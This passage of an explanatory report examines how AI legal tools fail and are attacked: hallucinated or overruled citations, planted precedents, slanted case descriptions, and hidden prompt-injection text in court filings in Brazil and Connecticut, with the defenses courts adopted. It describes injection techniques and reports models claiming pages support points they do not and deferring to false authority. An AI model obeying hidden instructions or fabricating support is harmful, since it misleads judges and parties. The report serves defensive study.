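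Research tools also produce false claims of overruling without an attacker. In Magesh and colleagues' study, Westlaw's tool stated that a Nebraska court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision. A state court can't reverse the Supreme Court on a question of federal law, and the Nebraska opinion didn't cite *Millbrook*. Lexis+ AI made the opposite mistake with *Arturo D.*, a California decision that had allowed police to search a car for a driver's identification. It presented the decision as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overruled it.

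Lawyers guard against this with a citator, a service that records which later cases cite, follow or overrule a given case. Westlaw's is KeyCite and Lexis's is Shepard's. An overruling that exists only in a planted text should not appear in either. But Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener, a large free database of US opinions, doesn't record whether a case is still good law, so people without a subscription can't easily make this check.

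A citator can also mislead a user who checks only the case that the answer cites. In one test, Lexis+ AI relied on an outdated standard for judging abortion restrictions and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which carried a positive Shepard's symbol. *Reynolds* had described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court later overruled. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated propositions from overruled cases with no citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it suppressed citations to cases with a KeyCite warning but kept the sentences based on them, which would keep readers from seeing the warning.

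### Do models weigh dates and authority sensibly?

Experiments that remove individual cues have had mixed results. In the attack on knowledge graphs by Liang and colleagues, leaving out the date of the supposed change weakened the attack more than leaving out any other element. In CorruptRAG, no single word mattered much. Deleting the word that marked the old answer as outdated or the word that marked the new one as the latest lowered success on Natural Questions from 97% to 92% and 91%, respectively, and by only two points on HotpotQA. The rest of the text still implied that the answer had changed, so these small drops don't show that recency is unimportant.

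The evidence on claimed consensus is weaker still. Lu and colleagues varied the number of authorities they requested for a ToxicRAG text from five to 25 and saw little difference. A sensible reader might also give little weight to authorities beyond the fifth, particularly if nothing shows that the endorsements are independent. The experiment included no version without authorities, so it can't show whether naming them helped.

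On real legal questions, models have trouble working out for themselves which sources have authority. Magesh and colleagues judged that a source from the wrong court, jurisdiction or period, or one that a later case had overruled, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 23% of those from Westlaw's tool and 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a question about family and medical leave as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court covering three southeastern states. It had given older lower-court rulings the same weight as that court's recent, binding decision. In Vals AI's newer test, every participant except ChatGPT did worse on questions that involved several jurisdictions, by an average of 14 points, though there were only 14 such questions.

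Together, these results suggest that models may accept a statement that one source supersedes another more readily than they can work this out from the courts and dates involved. That would help an attacker, who can simply write such a statement. However, the evidence comes from different systems and mostly from older models, and none of these studies gave a model the same legal text with only its court or date changed.

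### Checking whether a passage supports a sentence

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) measured how well fourteen configurations of recent models judge whether a cited passage supports a sentence. He used about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. He altered genuine citations to point to an unrelated case, another case cited in the same document, or a different page of the correct case.

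The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to unrelated cases. In court opinions, they caught 74% to 93% of the swaps with another case from the same document but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. In briefs, they caught 52% to 83% of the wrong pages. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length raised its score on wrong pages in opinions from 48.5% to 59.8%. Some of the misses may not be real errors, since legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

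In one example, Verma took a citation for the securities-law principle that courts must read statements in context and changed the page number so that it led to a passage about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it by paraphrasing words that weren't on the page. In about two thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation claimed that the page expressly or explicitly stated the point. The model seems to have recognized the right case and subject and then assumed that the page supported the point.

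Stricter instructions to check the page itself helped the models catch more wrong pages, but also led them to flag more valid citations. With these instructions, GPT-4.1 caught 66% of the wrong pages in opinions instead of 38%, while its false alarm rate rose from 11% to 23%. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page for a citation that included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search could have flagged most of these errors.

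Verma gave the models the page to read, but in practice a checker also has to find it. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts, many with planted errors, and let models search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, including 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer.

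Some false alarms occurred because genuine cases were missing from the database. The test set contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed many of the others elsewhere. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a case is fake unless the database is complete.

### When the passage itself is planted

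A support checker can approve a wrong answer that cites a planted text, as in the building-guidance experiment. Even a perfect checker would approve it, because the attacker wrote the text to support that answer. Attackers who test their drafts on a language model, as in PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG, have in effect already run a support check, and a draft that passes their test is likely to pass the defender's check too.

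Support checking is still useful against a false citation in a filing, because the checker can compare the filing with an opinion that the filing's author didn't write. This advantage disappears when the checker reads the opinion from the poisoned store. If an attacker has added an invented holding to a genuine case there, the name, citation, quotation and holding will all match. Only a copy from outside the store, such as the one the court published, would reveal the change.

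## Describing a case so that the wanted precedents are found

Even when every text in the store is genuine, a party can influence a decision by choosing which facts of its own dispute to mention. Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about £180 of rent. The tenant writes that the heating failed in January and was still off after nine days and two complaints, and that the tenant then paid an engineer and deducted the cost from the rent. The landlord writes that the tenant paid £180 too little, that the lease forbids deductions without written consent, and that an engineer was due the next morning. Every statement in both accounts is true, but the tenant's account resembles past disputes about urgent repairs, while the landlord's resembles past disputes about unpaid rent.

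Selective framing of this kind can change which precedents the search returns, which of them the system treats as applicable, or how favorably the system views the new case even when the same precedents apply. A system that decides by counting the precedents' votes avoids the third effect. A language model that reads the precedents and then decides can be subject to all three.

### How two true accounts reverse a ranking

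Imagine an embedding with only two numbers. The store holds a precedent at (1, 0), in which a tribunal let a tenant deduct the cost of an urgent repair, and another at (0, 1), in which it ordered a tenant to pay withheld rent. The tenant's account lands at (0.8, 0.6) and the landlord's at (0.6, 0.8). All four lists have length 1, so cosine similarity is just the sum of the products:

| Account | Similarity to the repair precedent | Similarity to the rent precedent |
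|---|---|---|
| Tenant's, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Landlord's, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the system fetches only the nearest precedent, whoever writes the query gets the precedent that helps their side. The similarity between the two accounts is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so they are much closer to each other than to either precedent. Both accounts would pass a check that they describe the same event.

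Slanting the description works here because the dispute lies about midway between two lines of precedent. If the tenant's account were at (0.95, 0.31), the landlord would have to describe the event very differently to reverse the ranking.

Fetching both precedents would solve the problem in this tiny store, but not in a large one. If twenty repair precedents lay near (1, 0) and twenty rent precedents near (0, 1), a search for the nearest sixteen would return only repair precedents for the tenant and only rent precedents for the landlord. Real cases are more scattered, and the numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings.

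None of the experiments described below measured how much a slanted account changes which precedents a store returns. The effect could be large, because near-copies of the request had far more influence than other past cases in Yao and colleagues' refund experiment.

### Which precedents seem to apply

Now suppose the system fetches both precedents but counts only those with a similarity of at least 0.7, much as CaseLaw's thresholds do. If the system uses the tenant's account, only the repair precedent qualifies, and the tenant wins 1–0. If it uses the landlord's, only the rent precedent qualifies, and the landlord wins 1–0.

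When a language model decides what applies, experiments have to measure the effect. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, gave five models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked which of four crimes the defendant had committed. The three wrong choices were crimes that lawyers easily confuse with the right one. The researchers then attacked the rule, the facts or the conclusion by changing or adding a little text, and measured the relative loss of accuracy:

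loss = 1 − (accuracy after the attack / accuracy before it)

| Part attacked | Change | Loss across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Add the statute for a similar crime | 3% to 31% |
| Rule | Name a similar crime in the question | 11% to 27% |
| Facts | Replace an everyday word with a synonym | under 1% |
| Facts | Replace legally important words with legal synonyms | 5% to 10% |
| Facts | Add the legal elements of a similar crime | 11% to 37% |
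| Conclusion | Say that the defendant once committed a similar crime | 2% to 36% |
| Conclusion | Add a lawyer's or judge's opinion that it was a similar crime | 19% to 44% |

Legally loaded wording reduced the models' accuracy considerably, while ordinary rewording had almost no effect. The test closest to a slanted account added the elements of another crime, but it probably overstates the problem. The new text came at the end of the facts, where a careful reader might take it as a further allegation and reasonably reconsider. Even a school pupil's opinion that the defendant had committed the similar crime reduced the models' accuracy by 8% to 38%, so simply naming another crime may explain much of the effect.

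The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Hu and colleagues also tried some ways to reduce the effect of the added elements. Supplying the statute closest to the facts cut the loss from 37% to 13% for a Chinese version of Llama 3, but hardly helped Farui, a model specialized in law. Telling the models to reason step by step made little difference. Two worked examples, one of the correct crime and one of the similar crime, cut the loss from 31% to 3% for one model but raised it from 12% to 27% for Farui. So giving a model relevant past cases doesn't reliably keep it from being misled about a new one.

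AI models may be especially weak at judging whether a legal authority applies. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 questions about how acts of European Union law repeal, correct or extend one another. They altered details in the accompanying documents, such as when an act took effect or where it applied. Verified sources reliably helped the models on medical questions, but on legal questions the models struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones. Larger models were more inclined to defer to false authority. The researchers altered the documents, not the description of a dispute, but a party can obscure the same details by leaving a date or a place out of its description.

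### When only the judgment moves

The wording of a case can change a model's decision even when the model is given no precedents. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to decide US Supreme Court cases. They then rewrote each case to stress values favoring the side the model had rejected, while trying to keep the facts the same. The models changed their decisions in 40% to 49% of cases. Plain paraphrasing also changed 18.5% to 25% of decisions, so the slant accounts for roughly 17 to 30 percentage points. Describing the options more vividly had no clear effect beyond paraphrasing. The main results cover models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though the paper reports similar patterns in larger and commercial ones.

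It is debatable whether the facts stayed the same. In the researchers' illustration, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate." A moderator could reasonably treat those as different posts. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) makes the general point that if two wordings can legitimately be read differently, different answers aren't evidence of failure. The same applies to the tenant's and landlord's accounts, because a system that gave both the same answer would have to ignore either the broken heating or the lease.

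In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran a larger test of everyday moral judgments with 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, one of the forums that Chen and Zhang used. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault in each conflict. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about the rate expected by chance, because the models changed their verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Verdicts changed most often for conflicts in which nobody was to blame.

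Part of that 24.3% may come from the test's design, because the retold versions dropped the forum's jargon and the models received different instructions to match. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only how they asked for the verdict, for instance by requesting the explanation first, a model gave the same verdict under all three methods just 35.7% of the time. A developer's choice of prompt may therefore affect the outcome more than a party's choice of words.

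### Where models are steadier than people

Open appeals for sympathy work less well. In the war crimes appeal described earlier, sympathy for the defendant influenced the 31 federal judges but not GPT-4o. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran describe trying to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and even told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

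Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes a later experiment in which the same researchers found the same pattern with a newer model, GPT-5. GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided a case about a car accident, and the researchers varied several details, including how sympathetic the parties were. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, but the judges did not.

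Emotional appeals can even harm the person who makes them. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors in criminal cases. An emotional statement from the defendant could lead to a harsher verdict, perhaps because the simulated jurors treated it as a sign of guilt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found that adding a sentence in which the narrator denied wrongdoing often increased the blame. Human judges can also be influenced by things no party controls. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research in which a 10°F rise in temperature reduced favorable decisions by 6.55%.

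Steadiness may not be a virtue. In a lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges.

These results can be reconciled with the large framing effects in Hwang and colleagues' tests. When the law is clear, a defendant's likable character is easy to recognize as irrelevant. A slanted account of a close case stresses some relevant facts and leaves out others, so a model can't dismiss the account as irrelevant. Resistance to sympathy therefore probably gives a model little protection against a well-chosen set of relevant facts. This explanation is still a guess, because the two lines of research used different models and cases.

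### When advocacy becomes an attack

Courts expect each side to describe the case in its own favor. A lawyer who volunteered every unhelpful fact would serve the client badly, and a tenant who doesn't mention the lease has done nothing wrong if the landlord can bring it up. One-sidedness alone is therefore a poor test of whether a party is attacking the system.

Whether an opponent is there to answer matters more. When a party seeks an urgent order without the other side present, many legal systems require it to disclose the facts against it, because nobody else will. Automated systems often hear from only one side. A user who appeals the removal of a post usually faces no opponent, and neither does someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot. By the same reasoning, a one-sided account can do more harm in these settings and calls for a stricter duty of candor.

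False statements of fact and concealed commands to the model are clearly improper. Wording that a party chooses for its effect on the search is harder to judge. The tenant could run twenty versions of the claim through the tribunal's public research tool and submit the one that returns only favorable precedents, without saying anything false. Lawyers polish their arguments too, but they can't test drafts on the judge who will decide the case. A system that allows this kind of testing lets a party exploit a weakness in the software that has nothing to do with the merits. Limiting how often parties can query the live system would make this harder, though a party could still test versions on a public embedding model.

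### Hearing both sides

The traditional remedy for a partisan account is the opponent's reply. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) examined how well this works when the judge is a model. They took fifteen appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had four language models write arguments for both sides. Then 20 judge models, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, read the facts and one argument from each side and picked a winner. The advocates switched sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of advocacy would have sided with each advocate half the time.

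The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose the stronger advocate wins a share f of disputes whichever side it represents, and the merits settle the rest. Its overall win rate w is then

w = f + (1 − f)/2, so f = 2w − 1

Win rates of 58% to 71% imply that advocacy decides between 16% and 42% of these disputes. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, win rates ranged from 63% to over 90%, which implies that it decides between 26% and more than 80%. These were hard cases with no agreed answer, and advocacy should matter less in easy ones.

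Some of this influence is legitimate. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate model a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat the same model without the summary in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin. The judges were therefore responding partly to legal substance, which a hearing is supposed to supply. But the judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, although neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last.

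Many models often changed their decisions when given an argument with no reply. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide the cases with no arguments and then gave it an argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% to 11% of trials and GPT-5.1 in 17% to 19%, depending on the reasoning setting. Two DeepSeek models did so about three quarters of the time, and a mid-sized Qwen model 93% of the time. The models that changed most often need an opponent's reply most, but the reply helps only if they can tell which argument is better.

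GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning apparently could not. A one-sided argument changed its decision 82% of the time, although it had looked like the most impartial judge in the two-sided trials because the quality of the advocates affected it least. When the researchers repeated two-sided trials with the parties in reverse order, it switched to the other party in 58% of them, more than the 50% expected from random choices. Even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most stable judge, the order changed the winner in 11% of trials. A tribunal could at least catch these cases by running each dispute in both orders and sending it to a person if the decisions differ.

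All of these trials gave the judge a fixed statement of the facts, so they measured how arguments persuade but not what happens when each side selects its own facts. A reply could be more useful then, because the landlord needs only one sentence and little skill to mention the lease.

The landlord first has to know that the lease matters. Lou and Shin (2026) report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that about three quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer, and that such parties often omit important facts or bury them in a long story. To imitate poor drafting, they took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and either scattered typing errors through them or surrounded them with irrelevant sentences about scenery. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. The sample is tiny, and they present it only as a starting point.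 Still, the result suggests that a hearing between a skilled party and an unskilled one may leave much of the slant in place, since the model may overlook the fact that would have corrected it.

Human judges also face unequal advocates. Suttle notes in *Judge Dread?* (2026), an article for Irish lawyers, that nobody knows whether models are more or less persuadable than judges, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

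### Neutral summaries and several searches

A system could also reduce each account to a plain list of facts before searching, much as CaseLaw summarizes posts. This removes loaded wording but can't restore a missing fact, such as the lease that the tenant's account omits.

Neutral rewriting also changes outcomes. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, retellings meant partly to remove the narrator's stance altered 24.3% of verdicts. The conflicts being judged have no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether the neutral versions led to better verdicts. Telling a model to be objective may not help either. Hwang and colleagues found that existing remedies of this kind made their models more sensitive to framing. Their own method, which adjusts the model's activations, reduced the number of changed decisions, but it requires access to the model's internals.

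A list of facts may be more useful for finding gaps. A tribunal's form could ask both parties whether the lease allows deductions and when the landlord arranged the repair, and the system could decline to decide until it has the answers. It would need a firm rule to wait, because in research cited by Lou and Shin, models filled in missing details with their own assumptions and answered anyway 41.1% of the time.

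Searching with several phrasings finds both precedents only if each precedent is the closest match for at least one phrasing. Rewordings of the tenant's account might land at (0.85, 0.53) and (0.75, 0.66), but both are still closer to the repair precedent. If the landlord's account is added, the average of the two accounts, (0.7, 0.7), is equally close to both precedents, and pooling the top result from each account's search returns both.

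Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results support the same conclusion. In 37.9% of their conflicts, the verdict stayed the same after the trivial edits but changed with the point of view. A developer who tested a system only with light rewording would have judged all those verdicts stable.

If there is no opponent, a model could write the account an opponent might have given and also search with that. The model would have to guess at facts nobody has mentioned, so the system should use the invented account only to find precedents, never as evidence. Pooling also includes the other side's precedents when they have little to do with the dispute, so a later step still has to filter out those that don't apply.

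## Hidden instructions in the documents a system reads

A party can also use a form of prompt injection, hiding instructions in a file as text that software will read but people won't see. These are harder for an opponent to answer than a slanted account, which is visible on the page.

### Why a model may obey a document

A language model receives everything as one sequence of text. If I is a court employee's request for a summary and d is the filing, the model works from

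I ⊕ d

where ⊕ joins one text to the end of another. An order inside d arrives in the same form as the request in I. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), a decision of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, says that this mixing of instructions and data sets prompt injection apart from traditional security flaws. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the operator's words priority. But this priority is a learned tendency, so a model can still follow the wrong text.

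Planted evidence, such as a false precedent, contains no instructions and misleads a model only if the model accepts it as true. A hidden instruction doesn't need to be believable, and a person who saw it would ignore it or report it. An operator can guard against planted evidence by keeping documents of unknown origin out of the store, but a court can't refuse a filing that might contain hidden instructions just because its author wants to win.

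### One file, two texts

A PDF file records which characters to draw and their position, size and color. A person sees the finished page, but most AI tools extract the characters directly. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for lawyers in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, explains that these tools treat color, size and position as secondary. The model therefore receives white words on a white page as ordinary text, even though a person can't see them.

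A person and a computer may also read different text in a scanned filing. Schlegel's *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a judge's article that predates the court cases below, describes how a scan often has a searchable text layer behind the picture of the page. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of letters into text, creates this layer. The computer reads the layer, which may not match the picture the person sees.

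An instruction can also sit in less obvious places. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, mentions file properties, zero-width characters, image captions, bibliographic references and the first letters of successive paragraphs. Some of these are visible, but few people would read them closely.

### The Parauapebas petition

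On May 12, 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers over white text in the petition that opened their client's case. The text was meant to make an AI tool write a weak reply to the claim. Because the defendant writes that reply, the text seems better suited to sabotaging the defense lawyer's software than the judge's, but the court treated it as an attempt to manipulate the justice system.

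Marques writes in *Prompt injection* that the court used Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges and staff in all of Brazil's labor courts draft rulings. A regional labor court in the south of the country developed it. According to that court's news item, which appears in English as the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passages while processing the petition, showed the user a prominent alert with technical details, and blocked them from further processing. The tool did not characterize the lawyers' conduct or propose a penalty. The judge examined the passages before deciding what to do.

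Sagin credits the judge with the discovery, while the Council's decision and the news item credit Galileu. Both accounts can be true if Galileu flagged the text and the judge confirmed the finding by changing the text's color.

The fine was 10% of the amount claimed, or about R$84,250, half the legal maximum. In the judgment, which Sagin quotes, the court held that the offense was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not the text had any effect. The text was very unlikely to have had any effect, because the defendant never replied to the claim.

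### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut suit over alleged privacy violations and discrimination, filed papers in July 2026 that contained white text in 3-point type. The text directed any AI system to side with the filing and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader found the text without help from AI, after he noticed unusual white space while reviewing the docket on paper.

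The judge ordered Elliott to explain and warned against concealing text, but Elliott's later filings contained more hidden text, this time jokes. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott called the original instructions an "audit" of the court's systems. The judge didn't find this credible.

Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision of August 6 at length. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the plaintiff's prompt injection had no effect on any ruling, but the judge punished the attempt anyway. Connecticut's new rule on AI requires people to verify a tool's output but doesn't cover corrupting its input, so the judge relied on the court's inherent authority. The judge compared the injected text to an improper private communication with a judge, which the other side can't see or answer.

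Elliott lost permission to file electronically but can continue the lawsuit on paper. The law firm Alston & Bird expects paper to prevent further attempts. Elliott objected that faint gray text could survive printing and enter the system when the court scans the page. That might work if OCR picks up the text, although white text wouldn't show up in print.

Neither case is evidence that hidden text has changed a decision, because Galileu blocked the instruction in one and there was no AI to mislead in the other. The cases also aren't evidence that it never happens, because an instruction that worked unnoticed would not lead to a sanction.

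### Later cases and a first count

By early June, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) had reported recent cases from São Paulo and Paraíba as well as Pará. That month, Rondônia's state bar association provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation over hidden commands (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026).

In September, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court found its first case of hidden instructions in a filing. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the filing contained the same hidden passage twice, with more than 400 words of argument and a suggested outcome. The lawyer admitted it and blamed distress over lower courts' failure to consider the issue. When voting opened on September 25, two justices supported a fine of R$3,242. One of them, Cristiano Zanin, said he doesn't use AI to analyze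 cases. Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026) credits the discovery to a tool the court's technology staff built to detect malicious interference.

Most of that hidden passage argued the case, as a legal brief would, so a filter that looks only for orders addressed to an AI could miss a text like it.

Five days later, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 over a single hidden line that seems meant to stop AI tools from working on the filing. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that the lawyer denied writing the line and said a colleague had prepared the document. If so, lawyers need to inspect their own filings as well as their opponents', as the law firm Holland & Hart recommends in *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

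The largest count comes from the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law. The court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by November 11, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026). This figure covers only the attempts the court detected, and it can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many filings the court checked.

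### The Council's guidance

The National Council of Justice approved guidance for the courts it supervises on June 9, 2026, four weeks after the Parauapebas judgment. Its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) distinguishes leaks of secret information from manipulation of a system's behavior. A fixed filter on the output can catch a leaked password because the operator knows what to look for. It is much less useful against a manipulated summary, which may look impartial while omitting one side's best argument.

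The note therefore focuses on checking documents as they enter the system. Software should record each passage's size, color, contrast, position and layer, and use these to send the model only the text an ordinary reader would see. White, tiny, overlapping or off-page text goes into a separate record, with its location and the reason for removing it, so that a person can review it. The note warns against deleting such text silently, since it may be evidence. It also recommends that courts record in the case file that hidden text was found, but leaves any penalty to the judge.

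The guidance briefly addresses tampering with retrieved sources. Under it, courts should check the quality, origin and integrity of any collection a system retrieves from, and whether it is up to date. They should also guard against poisoning, adversarial documents and unvalidated content. Auditors should test systems with malicious material in the collection, and incident plans should cover contamination of the collection.

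The note doesn't explain how to carry out these checks, and it leaves validating retrieval collections to the last of its three stages, the advanced measures. That seems late for any court whose filings feed a collection. A hidden instruction in a filing affects one dispute, but once the filing is stored in the collection, the instruction could affect every later question that retrieves it.

Converting documents to plain text can also remove the signs that text was hidden. Sagin describes Codex, a national repository that by 2023 held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents, all converted to plain text. Sagin expects this to make hidden text easy to find in an audit. An auditor could read the text, but would need the original file to tell that it had been hidden, because plain text doesn't preserve color or size.

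### Cleaning the text and checking the page

Brazilian courts have published much more advice about defenses than data on how well they work. Neither the Council's note nor the Minas Gerais note gives a detection or false alarm rate for the defenses it recommends. Luis Felipe Salomão of the Superior Court of Justice told Bonin's magazine that all the systems in daily use have barriers against this kind of fraud. In the public documentation available after Parauapebas, Sagin found that court tools mostly relied on human review and logs instead of cleaning files. Galileu and the Supreme Federal Court's tool have caught real attempts, but we can't tell from those catches how many they missed.

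In principle, the two main ways of checking a file should catch different things:

| Where the instruction is | Filter on color and size | Comparison with the visible page |
|---|---|---|
| White or tiny text | Catches it | Catches it |
| Text behind an image or off the page | Misses it unless the filter also checks position | Catches it |
| File properties or comments | Misses it | Catches it if the software extracts them |
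| Captions, references or other visible text | Misses it | Misses it |

A filter needs cutoffs, so an attacker can evade it by choosing a gray slightly darker than the cutoff. Comparison avoids this problem by testing whether the text can be read. The software draws each page as an image, runs OCR on it, and looks for text extracted from the file that the OCR didn't find. For a rough manual check, Sagin and Alston & Bird both advise copying a PDF's contents into a plain text editor, where white text becomes visible.

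OCR makes mistakes, so automatic comparison will also flag honest filings. Suppose one filing in 10,000 contains hidden text, and the comparison flags every one of these but also one honest filing in 200. Out of a million filings, it would flag the 100 with hidden text and about 5,000 honest ones, so only 2% of the flags would be correct. A reviewer could dismiss many of the false flags quickly, because a misread word looks nothing like a paragraph of instructions, but in a busy court even quick reviews would take considerable time in total.

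A system could avoid the comparison by giving the model only the OCR text from the page image. White text would then never reach the model, but OCR errors would, and these may include wrong dates and amounts. Instructions in visible text would still get through.

### Separating instructions from data

No check on the file catches an instruction in plain view, so the model also has to treat the whole filing as material to analyze. The Council recommends wrapping filings and labeling them as untrusted data. The Minas Gerais note suggests that judges warn the model in their own requests not to obey commands in the parties' documents. In July, the courts of Acre adopted that note along with a federal court's protocol against prompt injection, according to CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

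Sagin calls such a warning simple but effective, but gives no measurements. The warning is just more text in the same sequence, so it can make the system less likely to obey hidden instructions but can't guarantee that it won't. Liang and colleagues put warning labels on doubtful sources, which also reduced their attack's success without stopping it, though that attack used false evidence instead of commands.

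The suggested warning from Minas Gerais also tells the model that, if it finds a hidden command, it should draft a section imposing the maximum fine and referring the matter to the bar and prosecutors. This conflicts with the same note's advice that judges should never let a tool weigh facts or decide the merits, and that they should warn a party before imposing this kind of fine. A false alarm would produce a draft penalty. It is safer to report the text and leave the rest to the judge, as Galileu does.

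Newer models may resist crude commands without any special warning. 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to rule. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about prompt injection, replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is mildly encouraging, but it was a single trial, and a denial was likely anyway because the court had already refused the same request. ChatGPT also seems to have mentioned the hidden text only when asked, so a judge who didn't ask would get no warning.

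A second model can check the first one's work, as the Minas Gerais note proposes, but if it reads the same unfiltered filing, it is exposed to the hidden text too. It would be more useful to give the second model only the visible text and have it look for claims or omissions in the summary that the visible text can't explain.

Designers can also limit the effect of a hidden instruction that a model follows. The Council recommends fixed formats, such as a summary with separate fields for facts, requests and disputed points, each linked to a page. It also suggests flagging any output from a summarizing tool that sounds like a ruling. In a system that decides by counting votes, like CaseLaw, a hidden instruction can't directly influence the final decision. But an instruction hidden in a post could still distort the summary that CaseLaw uses to search for cases, and so change which cases get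 a vote.

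## Court decisions that relied on cases that do not exist

Judges in the United States and India have cited invented cases in their decisions. Most of these cases seem to have begun as hallucinated citations rather than forgeries. By contrast, nobody has shown that a hidden instruction in a filing changed a ruling.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the incident that made the problem famous, the fake cases were discovered before the court relied on them. The plaintiff's lawyers, who were suing the airline Avianca over an injury, used ChatGPT for research because their own subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers defended them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined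 the lawyers and their firm $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Legal databases have since had to decide how to display invented cases such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which the brief cited.

### What a count of 2,184 cases measures

The usual source for the scale of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put its total at 712 decisions in late December 2025. The total was 1,455 by mid-May 2026. On October 10, it was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. The database has grown by about five entries a day for most of 2026. *100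 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October.

Charlotin adds a decision when the court found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by AI. He leaves out most cases in which one party merely accused the other, and doesn't try to track every fake citation. Many entries record only a warning. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, and lawyers account for 587. Vaquill AI found that only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction.

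The total depends on three quantities:

entries = F × r × d

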